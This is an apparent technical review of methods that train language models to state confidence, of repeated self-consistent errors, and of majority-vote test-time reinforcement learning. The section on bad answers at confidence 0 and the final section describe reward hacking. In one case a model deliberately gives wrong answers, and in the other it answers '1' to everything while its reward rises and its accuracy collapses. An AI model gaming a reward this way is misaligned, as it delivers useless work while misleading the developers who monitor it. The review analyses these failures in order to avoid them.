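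A different weighting would change where the expected reward switches sign. If right answers earned r × s and wrong ones lost (1 − r) × s, the expected reward would be (q − (1 − r)) × s. With a 5% tolerance, higher confidence would raise the expected reward only for answers with more than a 0.95 chance of being right. He and colleagues use the same balance in their reward for answering or abstaining. The drawback for CARE is that right answers would earn nothing at a tolerance of 0.

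### Crowding sorts the answers

On its own, the coverage reward would separate answers into two groups, one at each end of the confidence scale. The formulas suggest that crowding produces the fine order within the upper group. The rewards for variety penalize popular confidence values, and the penalty is the same for every answer that uses them. But the benefit of a higher value is proportional to 2q − 1, so it is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

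Suppose two answers have chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of being correct, and the threshold is 0.5. Raising the confidence from 0.75 to 0.95 increases s by 0.14, which adds 0.112 to the first answer's expected reward and 0.028 to the second's. If the crowding penalty is 0.05 larger at 0.95 than at 0.75, the first answer has a higher expected reward at 0.95 and the second at 0.75. Whatever the size of the penalty, if a higher confidence increases the second answer's expected reward, it also increases the first's.

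Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed parts of the reward one at a time, training on mathematics and testing on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | C@5 | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 12.1% |
| Coverage reward for a tolerance of 0 only | 33.1% | 12.7% |
| Without the uniqueness reward | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| Without the entropy reward | 20.1% | 14.7% |
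| Without any coverage reward | 16.3% | 19.3% |

The Brier term could in theory have produced the order, because it is optimized when confidence equals q. But removing it made little difference, even though it had twice as much influence on the updates as the coverage rewards in the first 50 steps.

The last row can be compared with RLCR, which has a C@5 of 0.8% and an AURC of 19.3% on the same problems. Adding the two rewards for variety to a Brier reward raised C@5 considerably and left AURC unchanged, though the comparison is rough because RLCR also weights its Brier term differently. The coverage reward accounts for the improvement in AURC, while C@5 depends on both kinds of reward. Rodriguez and Rohrbach don't report a run with the coverage reward but without either reward for variety, which would have tested the crowding explanation directly.

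### RLCR, RLSR, ORCE-SC and CARE on the same model

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B, trained either on mathematics problems or on HotpotQA. ORCE-SC, Rodriguez and Rohrbach's adaptation of ORCE, keeps the reward based on Spearman correlation but uses it in GRPO and has one model write both the answer and the confidence.

| Training and test questions | Measure | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR | ORCE-SC | CARE |
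| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, tested on three mathematics datasets | C@5 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 42.4% |
| | AURC | 31.0% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 12.5% |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | C@5 | 0% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |
| | AURC | 50.1% | 38.7% | 51.0% | 40.9% | 37.7% |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | C@5 | 0% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% | 74.7% |
| | AURC | 12.3% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
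| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | C@5 | 0% | 12.3% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| | AURC | 46.0% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 38.5% | 33.2% |

CARE does best in every row. Its accuracy on mathematics was 73.1%, the same as RLCR's, so the difference in AURC there comes from how the two methods order their answers by confidence. At that accuracy, a random order would have an AURC of about 27% and a perfect order about 4 or 5%. RLCR gets roughly a third of the way from random to perfect, and CARE gets nearly two-thirds of the way.

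The C@5 figures make the gap look larger than it is because many answers have the same confidence. On the 1,000 Big-Math test problems, the RLVR model used only four confidence values. At every threshold, between 33.8% and 35.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, so coverage was zero at every tolerance up to 30%. RLCR's coverage on these problems jumps from 0.1% at a tolerance of 15% to 68.3% at 20%. ORCE-SC accepts nothing at 25% and everything at 30%, as a model that always stated the same confidence would.

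Averages over datasets hide more of these jumps. At a tolerance of 10%, RLVR, RLSR and ORCE-SC all average 33.3% coverage on the three mathematics datasets, probably because they accepted every answer on the easiest dataset, GSM8K, and none on the other two.

As the error tolerance rises, CARE's coverage grows more smoothly and its advantage over RLCR shrinks. Averaged over the same three datasets, coverage at a tolerance of 20% is 76.4% for CARE and 57.0% for RLCR. At 30%, the figures are 91.4% and 91.2%, so CARE offers almost no benefit to a user who accepts that error rate.

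There is still plenty of room for improvement at strict error tolerances. On the Big-Math problems, a user with a 1% tolerance could accept only one of the CARE model's 1,000 answers, because an error came almost at the top of the confidence ranking. With the separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to judge an RLVR model's solutions, the user could accept 12.1% of answers at that tolerance. At a 5% tolerance, CARE did better, allowing 34.5% of answers to be accepted, compared with 25.5% for the classifier.

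RLCR also has difficulty at strict error tolerances on a larger model. When He and colleagues compared it with their own method on a 30-billion-parameter model, the two performed similarly overall, but their method could abstain more and reach lower error rates than RLCR could.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach repeated the comparison with RLCR on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model from Google. With training and testing both on HotpotQA, CARE's C@5 was 58.2% and RLCR's was 0. With both on mathematics, CARE's C@5 was only 0.7%, but at a tolerance of 10% CARE accepted 37.7% and RLCR accepted 0. Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. The 42.4% from Qwen is therefore a poor predictor of another model's result.

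BC-Beta, a variant of RLCR that gives extra weight to very low and very high thresholds, had a lower (better) AURC than CARE on the six datasets outside HotpotQA (30.5% against 33.2%). It also answered more of those questions correctly (63.4% against 58.0%), which lowers AURC regardless of how well confidence ranks the answers.

### Why RLSR falls behind RLCR here

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RLSR had a better average AURC than RLCR on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found the reverse with the same base model and largely the same test questions. Comparing the two papers' AURCs helps to show where the results changed.

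| Training and test questions | RLCR in Luo and colleagues | RLCR in Rodriguez and Rohrbach | RLSR in Luo and colleagues | RLSR in Rodriguez and Rohrbach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, three mathematics datasets | 26% | 19.3% | 24% | 21.7% |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 46% | 36.6% | 41% | 37.7% |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 47% | 38.7% | 45% | 51.0% |

In the first two rows, RLSR did better than in its own paper, but RLCR improved by much more, so the reversal there comes from a stronger RLCR rather than a weaker RLSR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the RLCR model released by Damani and colleagues, which was trained by updating all its weights. Luo and colleagues retrained RLCR themselves with the smallest possible add-on to each layer (a LoRA adapter of rank 1), and on mathematics they trained it for only half a pass through the data. RLCR may need more training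 than that.

The third row looks different because RLSR itself got worse. Its accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets was 43.9%, compared with 56.6% for RLCR. Forgetting is a plausible cause, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained all the weights, whereas training small add-ons limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Luo and colleagues had already suspected forgetting when RLSR did badly with smaller batches.

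Two other differences from the original RLSR setup could affect the comparison. CARE's setup uses pools of 384 completions instead of 1,536, which makes RLSR's weights near the top of the ranking noisier. It also includes a separate reward for correct answers, which the original RLSR doesn't have. Rodriguez and Rohrbach don't describe how they balanced RLSR's reward against the others. They tried several settings for CARE but mention no such search for RLSR.

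RLSR and RLCR differ on mathematics by 2.4 points in one paper and by 2 points in the opposite direction in the other. Neither paper repeated the mathematics training runs to measure how much the results vary. On MATH-500 alone, RLCR was already ahead in Luo and colleagues' results, 33% against 36%. The evidence doesn't settle which is better, but CARE's 6.8-point lead over RLCR is less likely to be due to chance.

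RLSR and ORCE-SC also seem to have been trained without the two rewards for variety. Since removing the entropy reward alone cut CARE's C@5 by more than half, some of CARE's lead over them probably comes from those rewards rather than the coverage reward. Adding the same two rewards to RLSR would be an easy way to test this.

ORCE-SC trains answers and confidence together, which Li and colleagues worry can damage accuracy, yet it had the highest accuracy on mathematics of all the methods, 75.0%. We can infer little from these results about the full ORCE method, which uses a separate confidence model.

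### Fresh completions matter more than a large pool

A threshold's quality depends on the pool used to compute it. In a pool of 32, tolerances of 0 and 1% always give the same threshold, and a tolerance of 5% allows one error only once at least 20 answers are accepted. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tried five pools when training on mathematics.

| Pool | Completions | C@5 | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
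| One question | 32 | 0% | 19.9% |
| 12 questions on one processor | 384 | 42.4% | 12.5% |
| 72 questions on six processors | 2,304 | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| Buffer that includes earlier steps | 5,000 | 0% | 24.3% |
| Buffer that includes earlier steps | 10,000 | 0% | 33.9% |

The CARE paper attributes the smallest pool's failure to unstable thresholds. Another possible explanation is that this pool alone lacks comparisons between different questions, which selective prediction requires. Testing a pool of 32 completions to 32 different questions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

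The choice between 384 and 2,304 is less clear than it looks from the C@5 column. The larger pool did better on unfamiliar subjects, with a C@5 of 18.2% against 15.9% and an AURC of 34.3% against 37.7%.

The two buffers did badly because they mix in completions from older versions of the model. Each step produces 2,304 new completions, so if all six processors shared the buffer of 10,000, it would hold only about the last four steps. Even so, it gave an AURC of 33.9% at an error rate of 26.7%, which is worse than a random order. The rewards for variety may have contributed, because they would favor values that were rare a few steps ago, and many completions could move to the same value before the buffer contained enough of them to lower the reward.

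### Recalibrating after training

CARE doesn't train confidences to match the chance of being right, and its entropy reward works against such a match. If the model spread its confidences evenly from 0 to 1, their mean would be 0.5, so with an accuracy of 73%, ECE would be at least 0.23.

A developer can correct the numbers afterwards without disturbing the order. Rodriguez and Rohrbach fit a curve with two parameters to 1,000 graded mathematics questions or 500 from HotpotQA:

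new confidence = σ(a × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) + b), with a greater than 0

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, confidences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.48, 0.73 and 0.89. Since a is positive, the curve always rises, so AURC, AUROC and coverage at every tolerance stay the same.

The next table gives results after recalibration, on the same kind of questions as in training.

| Training | Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
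| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.678 | 0.166 | 0.087 |
| | CARE | 0.837 | 0.148 | 0.125 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.788 | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| | CARE | 0.807 | 0.098 | 0.080 |

RLCR still has a lower ECE than CARE on familiar questions after CARE's correction. On unfamiliar questions, CARE has the lower ECE after training on mathematics (0.221 against 0.257), and the two tie at 0.274 after training on HotpotQA. All of these ECEs on unfamiliar questions are too high for a user to take a confidence of 0.9 at face value.

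The equal Brier scores on HotpotQA make CARE's confidences look slightly better than they are relative to RLCR's, because CARE's model was more accurate. It was right 87.6% of the time, so stating 0.876 for every answer would have scored 0.109. The RLCR model was right 86.1% of the time, so stating 0.861 for every answer would have scored 0.120. RLCR's confidences therefore improved more on a constant than CARE's did, despite their lower AUROC. Part of CARE's shortfall is calibration error that a more flexible rising curve might remove. An ECE of 0.080 adds at least 0.080², or about 0.006, to the Brier score.

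### Bad answers at confidence 0

Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that carelessly raising the weight of the coverage rewards can teach a model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. This can happen because, with a threshold of 0.9, the coverage reward is 0.81 for a wrong answer at confidence 0 but 0.01 for a right answer at confidence 1.

The reward for correctness has to outweigh this. Consider an answer at confidence 0 with a chance q of being right, and let w be the total weight of the coverage rewards. With CARE's weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for the Brier term, and one threshold τ for all tolerances, the expected reward is

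0.1 + wτ² + q × (0.4 − 2wτ²)

The format reward and the rewards for variety don't depend on q, so leaving them out changes nothing here. Trying to answer correctly increases the reward only if the bracket is positive, which requires wτ² to be below 0.2. CARE's weight of 0.1 satisfies this for any threshold. At a weight of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.9, wτ² is just over 0.2, and a model that has stated a confidence of 0 on a hard question gets slightly more reward by making sure its answer is wrong. High thresholds are normal when a model is overconfident, so this problem is probably most likely early in training.

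### Do rewards for single answers push confidence to 0 and 1?

Rodriguez and Rohrbach motivate CARE with their criticism that RLCR and similar rewards push confidences to 0 and 1.

This is wrong about what RLCR rewards. RLCR's expected reward is highest when confidence equals the true chance of being right, whereas CARE's own coverage reward is highest when confidence is 0 or 1.

RLCR's confidences don't fit the criticism either. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's charts for the Big-Math problems, the RLCR model mostly states high confidences with one decimal place and almost never states very low ones. In Luo and colleagues' runs on HotpotQA, RLCR's average confidences were far from either end of the scale. RLCR's practical weakness is that it gives many answers the same few confidence values, which CARE's rewards for variety address directly.

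The criticism holds for one common version of GRPO. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, using the logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the prediction equals the true chance. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, ordinary GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value when the true chance was above one half and to the lowest when it was below. Removing the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards lowered ECE from 0.239 to 0.002 and raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82. With Qwen3-4B and real gene-editing experiments, the same change lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.036.

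For example, suppose the Brier penalty scores two completions that predict 0.7 and 0.9 for an outcome with a true chance of 0.8. If the outcome is yes, the prediction of 0.9 scores better by 0.08, and if it is no, the prediction of 0.7 scores better by 0.32. These gaps cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.2 × 0.32. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes both gaps 2, so the prediction of 0.9 scores better by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The higher prediction has an average advantage whenever the true chance is above one half.

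This example assumes that both completions have the same outcome, as in forecasting. In question answering, completions in a group can have different labels, so the effect is less clear-cut. The effect also can't explain RLCR's results, because Damani and colleagues left out the division.

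## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

RLCR, RLSR and CARE all need a reference answer for every training question. Without references, a developer can use agreement among completions to estimate correctness. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement rate is 1, the same as if it gave the right answer every time. Sampling more completions can't remove this bias, because it only brings the rate closer to the model's probability of giving that answer, which can be very different from the probability that the answer is right.

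Extra completions add little when their errors are alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two estimates by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging K estimates whose errors have a correlation of r is worth only this many independent estimates:

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For 30 completions from one model, the result is 1.10.

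### Training confidence to follow agreement

Suppose a developer trains a model's stated confidence to follow agreement, and the training works perfectly. The model then answers 100 questions.

| Completions | Questions | Right | Wrong | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 70 | 60 | 10 | High |
| Split | 30 | 15 | 15 | Low |

The 75 right and 25 wrong answers make 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A unanimous right answer ranks above a split wrong one in 900 pairs, a unanimous wrong answer ranks above a split right one in 150, and the other 825 are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (900 + 412.5) ÷ 1,875 = 0.70.

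That is about what RLCR achieved on HotpotQA, but this model is useless to anyone with a strict error tolerance. The developer can set a threshold that accepts either the 70 unanimous answers, of which 14% are wrong, or all 100, of which 25% are wrong, so coverage at 5% or 10% risk is zero. With some graded examples, the developer could lower the top confidence to 0.86, which would match the accuracy of the unanimous answers but wouldn't separate the ten wrong ones from the 60 right ones.

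### How common these errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled 15 more completions at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They used Llama-3.1-70B to identify wrong answers, and a manual review disagreed with it in 1 of 300 cases.

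Five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion answered questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a science question set. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

The count depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose the choice between two answers comes down to one token, and the model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.95 at temperature 1. All 15 samples would be wrong 46% of the time at temperature 1, but 96% of the time at 0.5. At a higher temperature, the samples for some of the errors in this count would probably have disagreed.

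Newer models have the same problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, with changes such as different wording, option order or language. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistency was still informative: 6% of answers scoring at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. But their figures imply that more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong at every threshold, so a user who tolerates at most 5% errors could accept none, as in the 100-question example.

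The error rate is much higher on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 completions per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's completions agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1's completions agreed more often than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. Students collected these data without recording the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions and again found higher agreement at the same accuracy.

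Voting can't correct errors that every completion shares. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a majority vote over five completions corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers to 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. When a frontier model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether this repetition reflects a stable preference for one wrong answer. They estimated each model's preferences on a question from some batches of completions, then used those estimates to predict agreement in another batch. In five open models, the preferences accounted for nearly all the agreement on wrong answers, so a new batch is likely to repeat the same mistake. For GPT-4.1, the share was 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on competition mathematics.

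Reasoning before answering makes errors more alike but also rarer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. If n completions to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, the chance that two wrong completions match is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the completions were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled in Althoubi's data, so voting captured about the same fraction of the possible improvement on MATH-500 with or without reasoning.

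### What a second model can detect

Tan and colleagues also tested four ways of detecting errors. The first uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), uses the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The other two are semantic entropy and a probe trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from each kind of error, over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets.

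| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy does worst on self-consistent errors and best on other errors. Its poor result on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors have the lowest possible entropy and a right answer can at best tie with them. If 92% of right answers are also unanimous, AUROC is 0.46, because each tie counts as half. A better measure of agreement wouldn't help, because the samples agree completely for both these errors and the unanimous right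 answers.

The probe results are more encouraging because the probe reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a dataset it was not trained on. The model's activations therefore distinguish many self-consistent errors from right answers, and a model could learn to state lower confidence in some of these errors if its training target assigned them lower confidence.

Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This takes much less compute than sampling new completions because the second model only has to read the answer.

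In the 100-question example, suppose a detector sorts the 70 unanimous answers, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. For a user who tolerates 5% errors, improving the detector's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 would raise the number of answers they could accept from about 29 to about 46.

Much of the benefit seems to come from using a better model, not just a different one. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 by itself and 0.879 when combined with the original probe. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the original probe zero weight. Using a different model also helps even when its probe is worse. A probe on the small Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of only 0.813, but combining it with the original raised the result to 0.845.

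### How far models share the same errors

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes, but Tan and colleagues found little overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Other measurements suggest much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models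 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These results are consistent with the 9.6%, which includes questions that the larger Llama model got right. The higher figures count only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from.

Models from today's largest developers also share errors. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess arises because hard questions are hard for every model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems. Every model tested also failed on 10 of 79 GPQA Diamond questions asked without answer options. The models may have given different wrong answers to these questions,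 in which case comparing the answers would still have shown that some were wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

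If two models each have an error rate of 20% (p₁ = p₂ = 0.2) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both are wrong together 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, making the second model more accurate helps more than making its errors less correlated with the first's. In tests of 15 open models with one kind of probe, choosing a partner from another family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

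### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues leave the causes open, but other studies support several.

A model that learned a common misconception from its training text can repeat it as consistently as a fact. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

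A controlled experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows why it matters whether the falsehoods in that text agree with one another. Half of the training answers were true and half were false. When the false answers followed one coherent rule, small models preferred the true answer in 47% of comparisons, about the same as chance. When the false answers followed two different rules, the figure rose to 79%. The models gave true answers about 48% of the total probability in both cases, so the figure rose because the false answers split the remaining probability, not because the models had become better at recognizing the truth.

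Gaps in the data may also lead different models to make up the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the modules that models made up for the programming language Rust appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other things they made up. The paper suggests incomplete training data as a likely reason.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) discusses one explanation, that a more frequent association in the training data outweighs the relevant fact.

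Agreement between samples is a much better sign of correctness for arbitrary facts that a model has to guess. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question.

Some repeated errors come from the test. Ding reports a GPQA question whose answer key lists B, although GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D, and notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabeled. The position of an option can also affect which answer a model repeats. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, so part of its agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content.

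### Right answers that look uncertain

Ambiguity can make agreement either too high or too low as an estimate of correctness. A model that always chooses a reading the answer key doesn't accept has high agreement but is marked wrong, while a model that alternates between two reasonable readings has low agreement even when both answers are acceptable. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives an example of low agreement from ambiguity, in which models spread their ratings widely when judging whether "Students who study more tend to get better grades" makes a causal claim. By contrast, a small model that misunderstood the word "bug" in a software context was confident and wrong.

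Questions with several right answers have the same effect, and so does a judge that puts two wordings of one answer into different groups. If this makes 12 of the 60 unanimous right answers in the 100-question example look split, the top group has 48 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its error rate rises from 14% to 17%. AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.62, even though the model's answers are as good as before.

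### What a reference answer changes

The bias in the 100-question example comes from using agreement to estimate correctness, not from sampling. If a developer grades the same completions against correct reference answers, the ten self-consistent errors have a success rate of 0 instead of an agreement rate of 1. If the split questions all have a success rate of 0.5, ranking by success rate gives an AUROC of 0.94 and raises coverage at 5% risk from zero to 60%.

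In Ding's data, the rank correlation between agreement and success rate was only 0.19 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, although both rates came from the same 50 completions.

Because SAGE uses no reference answers, it would train a model to be almost fully confident in wrong answers that it gives consistently. Training on success rates would instead teach the model to give those answers low confidence.

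A coverage of 60% is the best case, since the trained model has to recognize its self-consistent errors without seeing the references. The probe results suggest that it could recognize some of them. The references also have to be right. If the reference is B but the correct answer is D, a model that answers D every time has a success rate of 0, and training will teach it to assign low confidence to a correct answer.

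## When agreement becomes the training reward

A developer without reference answers can also use agreement to train the answers themselves. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the same unlabeled questions that it has to answer. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample many completions for a question, usually 64, and extract their final answers.
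2. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to completions that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model with GRPO, then sample again from the updated model.

If six of ten completions answer Paris and four answer Lyon, Paris becomes the pseudo-label. The mean reward is 0.6, so each Paris completion has an advantage of +0.4 and each Lyon completion has −0.6. A reference answer of Paris would have given the same advantages. If the right answer were Lyon, the vote would still produce these advantages, and all of them would have the wrong sign.

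### Gains when the vote is right

The reported gains are large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives these accuracies before and after TTRL. AMC is a set of US high-school competition problems that are easier than those in AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
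| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 71.7% | 50.4% → 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |

This is possible because a vote can be right much more often than a single completion. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over 64 completions then picks the right answer about 99.9% of the time. Training on the vote moves the model's accuracy on this question from 40% towards 100%, so that one completion gives the answer that a vote over 64 would have picked.

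Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the improvement is of this kind. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had learned to solve nearly all of the MATH-500 problems that its majority vote got right before training, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had learned to solve about 90% of its own. Both models also solved some problems that the first vote had missed, so that vote isn't a strict upper limit.

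Some of the largest gains probably come from learning to follow the expected format. In the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has no instruction training, gained 40 points on MATH-500. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained version of the same model started at 73.2% and gained fewer than five points.

How well the method works also depends on what the model can already do. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of TTRL raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.2% to 70.5%. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose only from 2.2% to 5.2%.

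### More completions don't correct a wrong majority

Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The next table shows how often the vote picks the wrong answer.

| Completions in the vote | Chance of a wrong pseudo-label |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 33 | 88% |
| 65 | 95% |
| 129 | 99% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error that behave differently here. Population-majority bias means that the model's most common answer is wrong, so even endless sampling would choose it. Finite-sample variation is the chance that a limited number of completions produces a different winner from endless sampling. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the vote picks the other answer. Then

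chance of a wrong pseudo-label = B + (1 − 2B) × V

With 65 completions and a 60–40 split, V is 0.05. The pseudo-label is wrong 5% of the time if the right answer has the 60%, and 95% of the time if it has the 40%. Sampling more completions shrinks V, which makes the pseudo-label more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Over a set of questions, the share of wrong pseudo-labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and the samples alone can't show which questions those are.

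The bias can then grow, because each update changes the model that produces the next vote. Suppose one round of training raises the wrong answer's share from 60% to 70%. The chance that a vote among 65 new completions picks it again is above 99.9%. The share keeps rising until every completion gives the same answer. Then every advantage is zero and training on the question stops. The right answer no longer appears in the samples, so only training on other questions could bring it back.

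Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded this process in a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME problems from 2025. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet the average share of the most common answer rose steadily towards 1 while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was larger on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

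In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause such declines. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using majority votes as the pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the pseudo-labels had been getting worse before the drop. When the researchers excluded the wrong pseudo-labels from the updates, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong pseudo-labels caused the drop, although excluding them this way requires the reference answers.

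### One answer to every question

A popular wrong answer can also spread from one question to another. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight completions per problem. A completion received a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and another 1 for putting its answer in the required format.

The model learned to answer "1" to almost everything. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, but a developer who watched only the reward would have missed this, because mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2. The true answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so the trained model was no more accurate than a program that always prints 1.

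Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because different questions share the parameters that determine how likely a particular answer is. If "1" wins the vote slightly more often than other answers, the updates make it more likely on every question, so it wins more votes. They prove in a simplified setting that a model that gives the same answer to every question is stable, because a rare different answer loses the vote and becomes rarer still.

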